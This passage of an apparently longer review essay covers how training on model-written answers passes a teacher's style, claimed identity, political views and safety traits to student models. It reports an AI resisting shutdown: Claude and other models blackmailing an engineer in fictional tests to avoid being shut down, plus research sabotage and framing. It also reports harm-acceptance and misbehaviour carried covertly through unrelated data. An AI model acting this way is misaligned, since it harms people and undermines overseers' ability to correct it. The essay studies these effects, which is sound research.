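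The participants didn't notice the difference in style. They rated the edited texts as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work from a draft in future. The measurements may exaggerate the difference, because each person's edited and unassisted texts came from different tasks. Wedding vows might differ in style from an apology even if the same person wrote both without help.

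When annotators write training answers by editing a model's drafts, the answers could also keep much of the model's style. Annotators probably have less reason to rework a draft than someone writing wedding vows, and the resulting dataset might pass for human writing. Asking them whether the answers sound like their own would not reliably reveal the problem.

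## What a student model takes from its teacher, by accident and by design

A student model can fail to pick up some of its teacher's habits even when they appear throughout the training set. In 2023, many people in the industry expected small open models to catch up with ChatGPT just by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained three base models, the largest a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT answers, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

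### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. ChatGPT's answers to a given request vary, so they also compared two of them with each other, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely any imitator could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
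|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Student models learned the authoritative tone from very little data, while their use of lists was still growing at 150 million tokens. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

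After training on the broad dataset, the 13-billion-parameter student's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that a thousandth as much imitation data can't supply what is missing. The same model scored 27 after training on a narrower dataset of about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written. Format may explain part of both the drop and the gain, because the test rewards exact, short answers and the broad dataset taught the model to be chatty.

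A copied style can also cause errors. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 long, expert answers written by people, many of them from online forums. The student then wrote long answers even on subjects it lacked knowledge of, often starting correctly and then filling the space with invented facts. When GPT-4 shortened the answers before training, the student's responses had less depth but were more factual and more helpful.

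How much a student takes also depends on how developers train it. Ghosh and colleagues compared full training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. LoRA mostly changed style words and the openings of sentences. Full training changed words of every kind and sometimes brought in material from training examples on other subjects. For example, one answer about the largest and shortest words in English included material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human experts traced 87% of a sample of false phrases to training answers on similar concepts after full training, compared with 13.9% after LoRA.

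### Later students learned skills too

The 2023 result did not hold for every kind of teaching. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with its reasoning model R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). These samples included long worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student clearly beat a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead, on every benchmark compared.

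Such a student seems able to learn ways of reasoning that its base model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 with the base model, counting a problem as solved if any of up to 256 attempts succeeded. If the student had only become more likely to produce what the base model could already do, the base model should have caught up when given enough attempts, but it did not.

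These students had stronger base models than the 2023 imitators, and they also trained on answers that showed each step of the work on tasks with checkable results. The older finding about narrow imitation already pointed in this direction. Distillation, the usual name for training a student on a teacher's output, has since become routine. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company records that found distillation in mainstream industrial use. However, the article describes it as a way to preserve selected skills rather than a leading model's full capabilities.

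Students that learned the teacher's skill also imitated its style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. These words may be part of the reasoning skill, since a model that writes "however" often goes on to reconsider a step. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students also reproduce their teacher's typical part-of-speech sequences, which helps identify the teacher afterwards.

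A student model imitates the dataset it is trained on, which may not resemble the teacher's usual behaviour. For *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry solutions by a much larger one, Kimi K3. Qwen3-8B went back over its own steps 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.27 times after, close to the 0.23 in Kimi K3's solutions. But Kimi K3 had seen the correct product of each reaction, so it may not have needed to search for the answer, and its instructions asked for a concise solution under fixed headings. Either could explain why it rarely backtracked.

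### Six pairs of students and teachers

Shimabucoro and colleagues set out to measure all the ways a student model changes when nobody is trying to pass on a particular trait. Their students were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral also served as teachers, which made six pairs, including two in which a model learned from its own answers (self-distillation). Each teacher answered the 52,000 everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset, which weren't chosen to bring out any trait, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. Each student then trained on one teacher's answers for a single pass, using a form of LoRA.

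The researchers then tested every model before and after training. They measured the length, vocabulary and reading difficulty of its answers to 100 new requests. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 300 toxic text openings 25 times each, then averaged the worst score for each opening. They used three more benchmarks to measure social stereotypes.

In the table, the Gunning fog index estimates reading difficulty from sentence length and the share of long words. A higher vocabulary score means more varied wording. The rows marked "none" give each model's profile before training, so they also give the profiles of the two teachers.

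| Student | Teacher | Answer length in tokens | Gunning fog index | Vocabulary variety | Worst-case toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 197 | 12.9 | 56.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | itself | 191 | 12.7 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | 330 | 13.8 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 199 | 12.4 | 55.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 257 | 12.2 | 62.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 285 | 13.5 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
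| Mixtral | none | 148 | 13.8 | 55.5 | 65.2 |
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 346 | 12.9 | 56.2 | 86.5 |
| Mixtral | itself | 134 | 14.6 | 64.4 | 71.1 |

Length changed most. Mixtral's answers became 134% longer after it trained on Llama 2 7B's, and Llama 2 7B's became 68% longer after it trained on Mixtral's. (In Shimabucoro and colleagues' figures, only Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length, although they write that both models' did.) Vocabulary variety rose by up to 16%, and toxicity rose in five of the six pairs. The Llama students' scores on seven general benchmarks barely moved, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes. Mixtral's average fell from 70.2 to 65.6 when the weaker Llama 2 7B was its teacher.

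Social bias fell in some cases and rose in others. On a benchmark of questions that don't give enough information to answer them, Mixtral relied on stereotypes 36% less after learning from Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 13B became 80% more biased about disability after learning from the same teacher.

Under self-distillation, answer length changed by less than 10%. The theory of training predicts this. If a model trains on its own samples, the average push on its parameters is

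$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The data already match the model, so there is nothing to learn. Real training departs from this ideal, for instance because of the limit of 512 tokens or because a model generates its most likely answers instead of sampling freely. Vocabulary variety shows that such departures can matter, since it rose by 13% and 16% in the two self-distilled models, more than when Llama 2 7B and Mixtral learned from each other.

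### Students that moved away from the teacher

Training on a teacher's answers does not always make a student more like the teacher. Mixtral's answers originally averaged 148 tokens, and Llama 2 7B's averaged 197. Training on Mixtral's answers lengthened Llama 2 7B's to 330 tokens instead of shortening them, and training on Llama 2 7B's answers lengthened Mixtral's to 346, well beyond its teacher's average. Llama 2 13B's disability bias score rose from 7.7 to 13.9, although its teacher scored only 5.7.

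All of this is consistent with the mathematics of the training loss, which covers only the training requests and doesn't determine what the student will do with a toxic text opening or any other prompt unlike them. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that, in distillation generally, a student can perform well while its predictions differ substantially from the teacher's, and that how closely they agree depends on the training data and the method.

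Length is also unusually sensitive to small changes in a model's predictions. If a model ends its answer with the same small probability after every token, the average length is 1 divided by that probability. For the average to rise from 148 tokens to 346, the probability only has to fall from 0.68% to 0.29%, which hardly affects the training loss. A student could therefore match its teacher's wording closely and still write much longer or shorter answers.

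The rise in toxicity probably has little to do with either teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier research in which training on harmless, useful data weakened a model's safety training. The 2023 models that imitated ChatGPT became less toxic, but they started as base models with no safety training to lose, and their data included ChatGPT's refusals.

If training itself changes every student, we can see the teacher's influence by comparing students of different teachers. Mixtral writes harder prose than Llama 2 7B, and all three students wrote harder prose after learning from Mixtral than after learning from Llama 2 7B. Length did not always follow the teacher, since Llama 2 13B wrote longer answers after learning from the teacher that wrote shorter ones. Simple copying seems to describe sentence-level style well but traits of the whole answer, such as length, badly.

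In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two altered versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They gave both versions and the original the same science questions, then trained students on each model's correct answers. Nothing in the data concerned safety. On a test that makes an AI agent choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding harm to people, the three teachers avoided harm in 25%, 51% and 56% of cases. The corresponding students built on Qwen2.5-7B did so in 31%, 46% and 59% of cases, and those built on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B in 28%, 45% and 52%.

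So an attitude can pass from teacher to student through correct answers about other subjects, even between models from different companies, though it doesn't always. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and the Granite students hardly differed. The students also didn't differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

### Students as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and training can change how a student judges them. Shimabucoro and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral choose the better of two answers to requests from a standard benchmark, both before and after training. Training Llama 2 7B on Mixtral's answers increased its agreement with Mixtral's choices by 13.2%, the largest increase they found. Models trained on their own answers made the same choice as their original versions more than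 80% of the time, and the base model still mattered more than the training data.

After training, each judge also chose answers from its teacher's model family more often. Llama 2 7B chose a Mixtral-based answer in 52.6% of comparisons before training on Mixtral's answers and 54.9% after. Mixtral chose a Llama-based answer in 39.4% of comparisons before training on Llama's answers and 43.8% after.

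I read these shifts as weak evidence of favouritism, because the judges' competence also changed. Llama 2 7B's agreement with human judges rose by 4.6 points when it learned from the stronger Mixtral, and a better judge would choose Mixtral's answers more often anyway. Mixtral's agreement with humans fell by 9.9 points when it learned from Llama. A judge that makes more mistakes chooses each side closer to half the time, and Mixtral moved in that direction. Experiments on preference leakage, a judge's bias toward models trained on data from the judge or its relatives, need to separate favouritism from changes in competence.

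### Choosing which answers to copy

Shimabucoro and colleagues call the unplanned changes passive inheritance. Their alternative, active inheritance, has a developer pick the training answers for a trait. For each request $x$, one or more models write a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of candidate answers. A function $f$ scores each candidate on the wanted trait, such as its length, and the student trains only on the winner:

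$$y^* = \arg\max_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}} f(x,y')$$

For an unwanted trait such as toxicity, the developer picks the answer with the lowest score instead. The score can be anything a program can compute, and the developer needs only text from the teachers.

Even a handful of candidates can change a dataset a great deal. If a fifth of a model's answers have some trait, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent candidates has it is $1-(1-0.2)^k$, which is 67% for five candidates and 89% for ten.

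The researchers tried five candidates from five models and ten candidates from a single model, Llama 2 7B. They also trained students on candidates picked at random, which is the most informative comparison. The table gives each trait before training, after training on random picks, and after training on selected answers.

| Trait and source of candidates | Llama 2 7B: before | Random | Selected | Mixtral: before | Random | Selected |
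|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, one model | 196 | 184 | 211 | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Length, five models | 196 | 344 | 326 | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Vocabulary variety, one model | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Vocabulary variety, five models | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity, one model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Toxicity, five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

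The largest reported changes are increases of up to 116% in length and 43% in vocabulary variety, and a fall of up to 40% in toxicity. Selection explains little of the increase in length. Mixtral's answers nearly doubled in length after training on random picks, and Llama 2 7B wrote longer answers after training on random candidates from five models than after training on the longest ones. Selection had its clearest effect on toxicity, which it cut by 21 to 29 points, while random picks changed it by a few points either way. Its effect on vocabulary variety was between these two.

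Selecting answers for one trait also passes on whatever else those answers have in common. One of the less toxic students refused to write a rant, saying it could not produce profanity or insults. Refusing lowers toxicity, but it is a different habit from being polite. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge they did not track what else changed when they selected for one trait. When they selected for length among five models' answers, Mixtral's average on the general benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 66.5.

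### Answers that give their reasons

Anthropic has used deliberate shaping on a much more serious trait. In an earlier study, its researchers found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced such behaviour. Most of the paper's experiments on training answers used Claude Sonnet 4. Across three kinds of fictional test (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime), it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

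They first generated many scenarios resembling the tests, had Claude respond, and used a yes-or-no score to keep about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to the tests.

A small calculation makes that less surprising. If Claude also misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, the selected responses are its ordinary responses with those 22% removed. The KL divergence between the selected and ordinary responses is then $-\ln 0.78$, or about 0.25 nats per response. The responses averaged about 3,000 tokens, so each one contained almost nothing for the model to learn.

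The researchers then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the responses, and deleted the instruction before training. In the most effective version, they told Claude to consider the role of AI agents carefully, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only responses with the right action, and many of these now explained the ethical reasons for it. In one, Claude notes that changing performance data would be falsifying records, calls the metric unfair and decides to object through proper channels. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 responses in every dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

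| Training responses for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Right action, no added instruction | 15% |
| Right action, with an instruction that brought out ethical reasons | about 3% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The reasons here are explanations in the visible response, since they had turned off Claude's hidden reasoning. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instruction also asked for deference and openness. A student trained on the responses without seeing the instruction learns to act as if the instruction were always there. A cleaner test would compare the same responses with and without the explanations.

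Their best dataset was less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, a security architect at a power grid wants to let automated defences act without waiting for human approval. Claude drafts an answer with instructions to follow its constitution, and a new instance of Claude rewrites it to follow the relevant passage more closely. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model's test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

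Almost all the improvement the developers wanted depended on the rewriting, the same operation that pulled the students' essays toward a model's own style. When the researchers left out this last step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below where it started, even though the model that wrote the drafts had already been instructed to follow the constitution.

Claude's unwanted habits also appeared in the pipeline. The researchers complain in their guidance for improving the prompts that too many open with "You are" and that the imaginary users introduce themselves by name. For a related set of training documents, they banned seven common names, including Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition.

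## When borrowed style changes a model's claimed identity and opinions

A student model trained on correct science answers can pick up its teacher's attitude toward harming people, even though none of the answers concern safety. The training loss alone doesn't explain this. One hypothesis is that during pretraining, a model learns which kinds of people and chatbots write in which styles, and what else is usually true of them. Training on a style would then make the model more likely to write as the kind of speaker who uses it, and the model could adopt that speaker's other traits too.

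Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a detailed version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training as refining one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training answer by asking what sort of character would give it. For example, a model trained on archaic bird names can begin to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and say there are 38 American states. On their account, this happens because most people who used those names lived then. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

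The hypothesis has a simple mathematical form if we treat training as updating on evidence. Let $s$ be a kind of speaker, $P(s)$ the weight that the pretrained model gives to that speaker, and $(x_i,y_i)$ the $n$ requests and answers in the dataset $D$. The new weight is

$$P(s\mid D)\;\propto\;P(s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,s)$$

Weak hints accumulate because the terms multiply. Suppose Claude is 1% more likely than some other assistant to write each answer. After 1,000 independent answers, the odds in favour of Claude have grown by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The true effect should be far smaller, because real training uses this evidence much less thoroughly and answers by one model repeat the same hints.

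If a dataset never names the model that wrote it, a student that merely copies the text can't learn the name from it. The formula predicts that a student that infers the speaker might still arrive at the name, but only if its pretraining text linked the name to the style.

### Students that call themselves Claude

An experiment posted on an online forum in July 2026 tested this prediction. It used 1,000 everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset with human-written answers. Six models answered the requests: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A filter removed examples that mentioned AI or named a model or company. Each student model trained with LoRA on the answers from one of these teachers, and a control trained on the human answers. The experimenter then asked every student 22 questions about identity, eight times each.

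The clearest results came from OLMo-3-32B, an open model that had only been pretrained. After training on the human answers, it claimed to be Claude in 5 of 176 replies (2.8%). After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, it did so in 93 of 176 (52.8%). Claude Sonnet 5's answers had about the same effect (54.0%). Claims to be GPT rose from 45.5% with the human answers to 70.5% with GPT-4o's.

Before any of this training, OLMo claimed to be GPT 25.6% of the time. Training on human answers alone, the control, raised that rate by 20 points, partly because OLMo had become more willing to name any model at all. Training on GPT-4o's text raised it by 45 points, of which only the 25 points beyond the control can be credited to that text.

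OLMo may have learned what Claude sounds like from its pretraining text, which includes conversations that people had with chatbots and posted online. The name ChatGPT occurs 62.8 million times in that text, and DeepSeek 65,831 times. Across nine pretrained models, the effect was stronger in those with more recent training data. After learning from GPT-4o, every model except Pythia, an old one, claimed to be GPT significantly more often. Claude's answers produced the effect only in more recent models, and Gemini's only in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. This trend doesn't prove that chatbot text in the pretraining data is the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in other ways too, and larger students also showed stronger effects than smaller ones of the same family.

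OLMo took little from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5, and across all the students, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 generally had less effect than older models from the same families. The experimenter thinks newer models have moved away from the styles that dominate the pretraining text, so a student can't recognise them. Claude Sonnet 5's success with OLMo doesn't fit this explanation very well. The names the students gave support it better. Students mostly named older, more famous models from the right family instead of their actual teacher, as we would expect if the names came from pretraining.

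Results varied much more among ten students that were already instruction-tuned. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen 3.5 model changed the most. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and the only change in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS was that it claimed to be GPT more often. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B changed much less than their pretrained versions. Developers often train a model to give its own name, which may have protected some of the students.

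### Taking the style away

Claude's answers might have conveyed its identity through their wording or their content, such as which points they included. To separate the two, the experimenter had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech, without formatting. For example, a list of territories under bold country names became sentences like "Brazil have many cities." The experimenter then trained three instruction-tuned students on the caveman version, choosing the ones that Claude's original answers had affected most.

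The effect almost disappeared in two of the three models. In DeepSeek-V3.1, claims to be Claude rose by 66 points with the original answers and by 28 with the caveman ones, so somewhat less than half of the effect remained. Wording seems to matter most, although DeepSeek-V3.1 apparently also responds to something in the content.

A weakness of the test is that the rewriting replaced Claude's style with the voice of a caveman, which doesn't resemble any chatbot's. That voice could suppress a claim to be Claude even if other signs of Claude remained. A rewrite in plain prose would be a better test and closer to what developers do.

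In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found a similar division without any training. When one model takes over a conversation that another model began, its writing shifts toward the first model's style. Having another model paraphrase the earlier turns removed much of the shift, and rewriting them in a third model's style shifted the continuation toward that model instead. Style can thus affect a model's output through the text in its context as well as through training, though this result concerns how the model writes, not who it claims to be.

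### A teacher that imitates another model

Ordinary model-written data has the style of the model that wrote it. A follow-up in August 2026 separated writer from style by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer the same 1,000 requests while imitating each of the other two. They did this once with instructions that named the model to imitate and once with instructions that showed three of its answers without saying whose they were. This gave twelve datasets, and training three students (a pretrained Qwen 3.5 model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B) on each one gave 36 fine-tuned models.

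The imitation partly worked. A classifier that could tell the three teachers apart 82% of the time scored the imitated model 13.7 points higher, on average, than when the teacher wrote normally. Giving the teacher three examples had much more effect (21.2 points) than giving it a name (6.2 points). The students also learned the borrowed style, and their answers to new, neutral requests moved 10.6 points toward the imitated model.

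Students trained on one model's imitation of another claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the same teacher's normal writing (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). They still claimed to be the model that wrote the text 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. This figure may overstate the writer's influence, because human answers also made students less likely to give their own names. For example, GPT-OSS already calls itself GPT, so part of the apparent effect of GPT-4o's answers could be that they weakened this habit less than human answers did.

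The result seems to count against the idea that speaking like Claude makes a student Claude. One possible explanation is that the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still gave the real writer the highest score for the student's writing, so a student that inferred the speaker from the style might have identified the real writer. But a stronger imitation didn't lead more students to claim the imitated identity. When Gemini imitated GPT from examples, the students' writing moved 30.5 points toward GPT over three training runs each, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

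Another possibility is that the classifier doesn't measure the signs of identity. *The persona selection model* doesn't assume that the Assistant is one consistent character, so a student could take its tone from one source and its name from another. That makes the hypothesis compatible with the follow-up but harder to test, since almost any mixture of traits would fit.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was again a partial exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, the student's claims shifted noticeably from Gemini toward Claude. The shift was larger when the instructions named Claude than when they gave examples, even though the examples changed the student's writing more. Perhaps the name led Gemini to imitate what Claude tends to say as well as how it says it.

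### What a different voice leaves behind

Developers who dislike a rewriter's style can tell it to write in another voice. The follow-up suggests this will change how the student writes, particularly if the instructions include examples, but the student may still pick up other traits tied to the rewriter. A style check on the rewritten data wouldn't reveal those traits, since the students in the follow-up moved toward the borrowed style but still gave the writer's name as their own. However, the experiment measured only one such trait, and its answers were written from scratch. A rewriter that starts from a human answer has less room to add its own traits.

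Other work confirms that a model's text can often be identified even after it is rewritten. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of eight models had written a text. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the original answers, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and 72% of the time after a language model had paraphrased them in full. It was still right 56% of the time after the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters, and trimmed the beginning and end of each text.

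A teacher model's mark on its student can also survive further training of the student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* examined twelve public models derived from two students of DeepSeek's R1 and found R1's signature in all of them. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) also found that grammatical patterns help identify a teacher. An instruction to sound warmer or more formal may not change these patterns much.

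None of this shows that a detectable mark changes a student model's behaviour in ways a user would care about. A classifier can detect the mark from a preference for one sentence pattern over another, and inheriting that preference doesn't make the student worse.

### How much a claimed name means

A student model that calls itself Claude may have taken little else from Claude. The July experiment tested this with the largest Qwen 3.5 model, which claimed to be Claude 4.0% of the time when trained on human answers and 40.3% when trained on Claude Sonnet 4's. The students and teachers answered 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, while every Qwen student did so significantly more often. The student trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, whereas Claude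 hedged every time.

Qwen's positions may be unusually hard to change, though. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, also from July 2026, tested seven models with a one-line instruction saying they were Claude. On six sensitive Chinese topics, the share of uncensored answers from GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, rose from 17% to 85%. An older Qwen model gave no uncensored answers under any name. So a name can change the positions some models take, and the Qwen experiment might have found such a change if it had used GLM.

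Even GLM's change wasn't specific to Claude, because telling it that its developer was a Western laboratory also raised the share, to between 62% and 81%. When told it was Claude, GLM also wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its replies to another set of questions, compared with 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that learned about Claude mainly from other people's text.

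The names models give themselves are also unstable. In the same tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten conversations without any prompting. Three days later the claims had stopped, probably because the company had changed something on its servers. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, more than a third claimed at least once to be a model from another company or family. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT on one question and DeepSeek on another. Tian found that a current DeepSeek model calls itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

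A model calling itself by another model's name is weak evidence that it trained on that model's answers. OLMo claimed to be GPT in nearly half of its replies after training on answers that people wrote. Observers have still treated such slips as proof of where a model's training data came from. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes the stir in January 2026 when users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and calls this a signal that it had trained on data from Anthropic. Anthropic has separately accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers without permission.

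All the figures from the July experiment and most from its August follow-up come from a single training run per condition. The July experimenter didn't tune the training settings and regards the work as a proof of concept. Large effects, such as the rise from 2.8% to 52.8%, are unlikely to be noise, but smaller differences between particular models could easily change in a second run. The follow-up found a similar pattern across teachers and students. In one unexplained case, training on GPT-4o's answers instead made the Qwen student claim to be GPT 25 points less often.

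### Political answers after a change of voice

Style alone may also shift a model's opinions, which matter more than the name it gives itself. In an experiment reported in April 2026, GPT-4o-mini rephrased 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. It rated nearly all of the rephrased excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The shift was smaller but didn't disappear when half of the training text was left in Wallace's own words.

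The speaker hypothesis explains this easily, because text that sounds like Trump makes Trump-like speakers more probable, along with their politics. The style is visible in the text, so this isn't subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through text that shows no sign of it. But the rewriting may have changed more than the style. Someone who imitates Trump's tweets will tend to add boasts and scorn for opponents, which express an attitude as well as a manner. The rating for political bias might not have detected that, particularly since the same model did both the rewriting and the rating. This evidence, too, comes from a forum post about one model and one questionnaire.

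Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) controlled the content more closely in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They took accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety and made a version with the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine. They then trained GPT-4.1 on that version and tested how it responded to users with dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When asked about a phone mast that was supposedly causing intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the user, but the retrained one sympathised. Training on answers with pseudoscientific content had a far larger effect, lowering the score to 0.10.

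They also had a language model score answers for credulity across many subjects. On health questions, the score rose by 0.49 from a baseline of 0.10 after training on the wellness version, but changed by 0.06 after training on the plain version, which had the same facts. Part of the rise is probably due to vocabulary, because the scale counts wellness language as well as credulous claims, and the score also rose by 0.27 on control questions. The weaker pushback is therefore better evidence that a change of tone affected what the model would endorse. Even in that case, the tone carried some content, since the wellness voice described food in terms of purity and contamination.

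A change of tone can also weaken a shift in opinions. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers with a right-wing slant and, separately, on 200 with a left-wing slant, all in academic prose. Its answers moved in the matching direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. The shifts were smaller when they first rewrote the economics answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant, keeping the content. If the speaker hypothesis is right, this is because an economist who always favours free markets is a recognisable type with recognisable views on other matters, and the assistant's tone no longer suggests that type of person. A rewriter's bland style may then help limit such shifts by hiding who wrote the original answers.

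Mixing in other data only partly helped, as it had with the essay on evolution. With an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-wing version kept about half of its shift. It remained significantly different in all ten political categories, while the right-wing version did so in two.

The hypothesis also failed a test in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026). Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. He had predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies moved away from the original model's political answers, but in similar ways and without a clear partisan direction. They may have changed because they had learned to state opinions, which the original model usually declined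 to do, or because they had become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their most extreme answers, some of the explanations were nonsense.

Predicting which speaker a model will come to resemble is evidently much harder than recognizing that speaker after training. A developer can get some indication by showing the model a few of the training answers as examples before training, then asking it about other subjects. Graham and colleagues found that five examples usually shifted GPT-4.1's answers in the same direction as training did, though less far. Describing the speaker in the instructions predicted the effect of training less well, because it changed the model's tone a great deal but its views less consistently. Training sometimes produced a substantial shift even where the five examples had changed nothing.

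## Traits that pass through accurate paraphrases

When a change of voice shifted a student's opinions, it also left traces a reader could find, such as talk of purity in answers about food. Research on subliminal learning suggests that developers may not be able to prevent such shifts just by asking the rewriter for plain paraphrases and discarding any that change the meaning. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait.

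Cloud and colleagues (2025), who discovered the effect, told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed outputs that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also made a model that behaved badly in many situations, and its number lists passed on the bad behaviour even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

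### Why the starting weights matter

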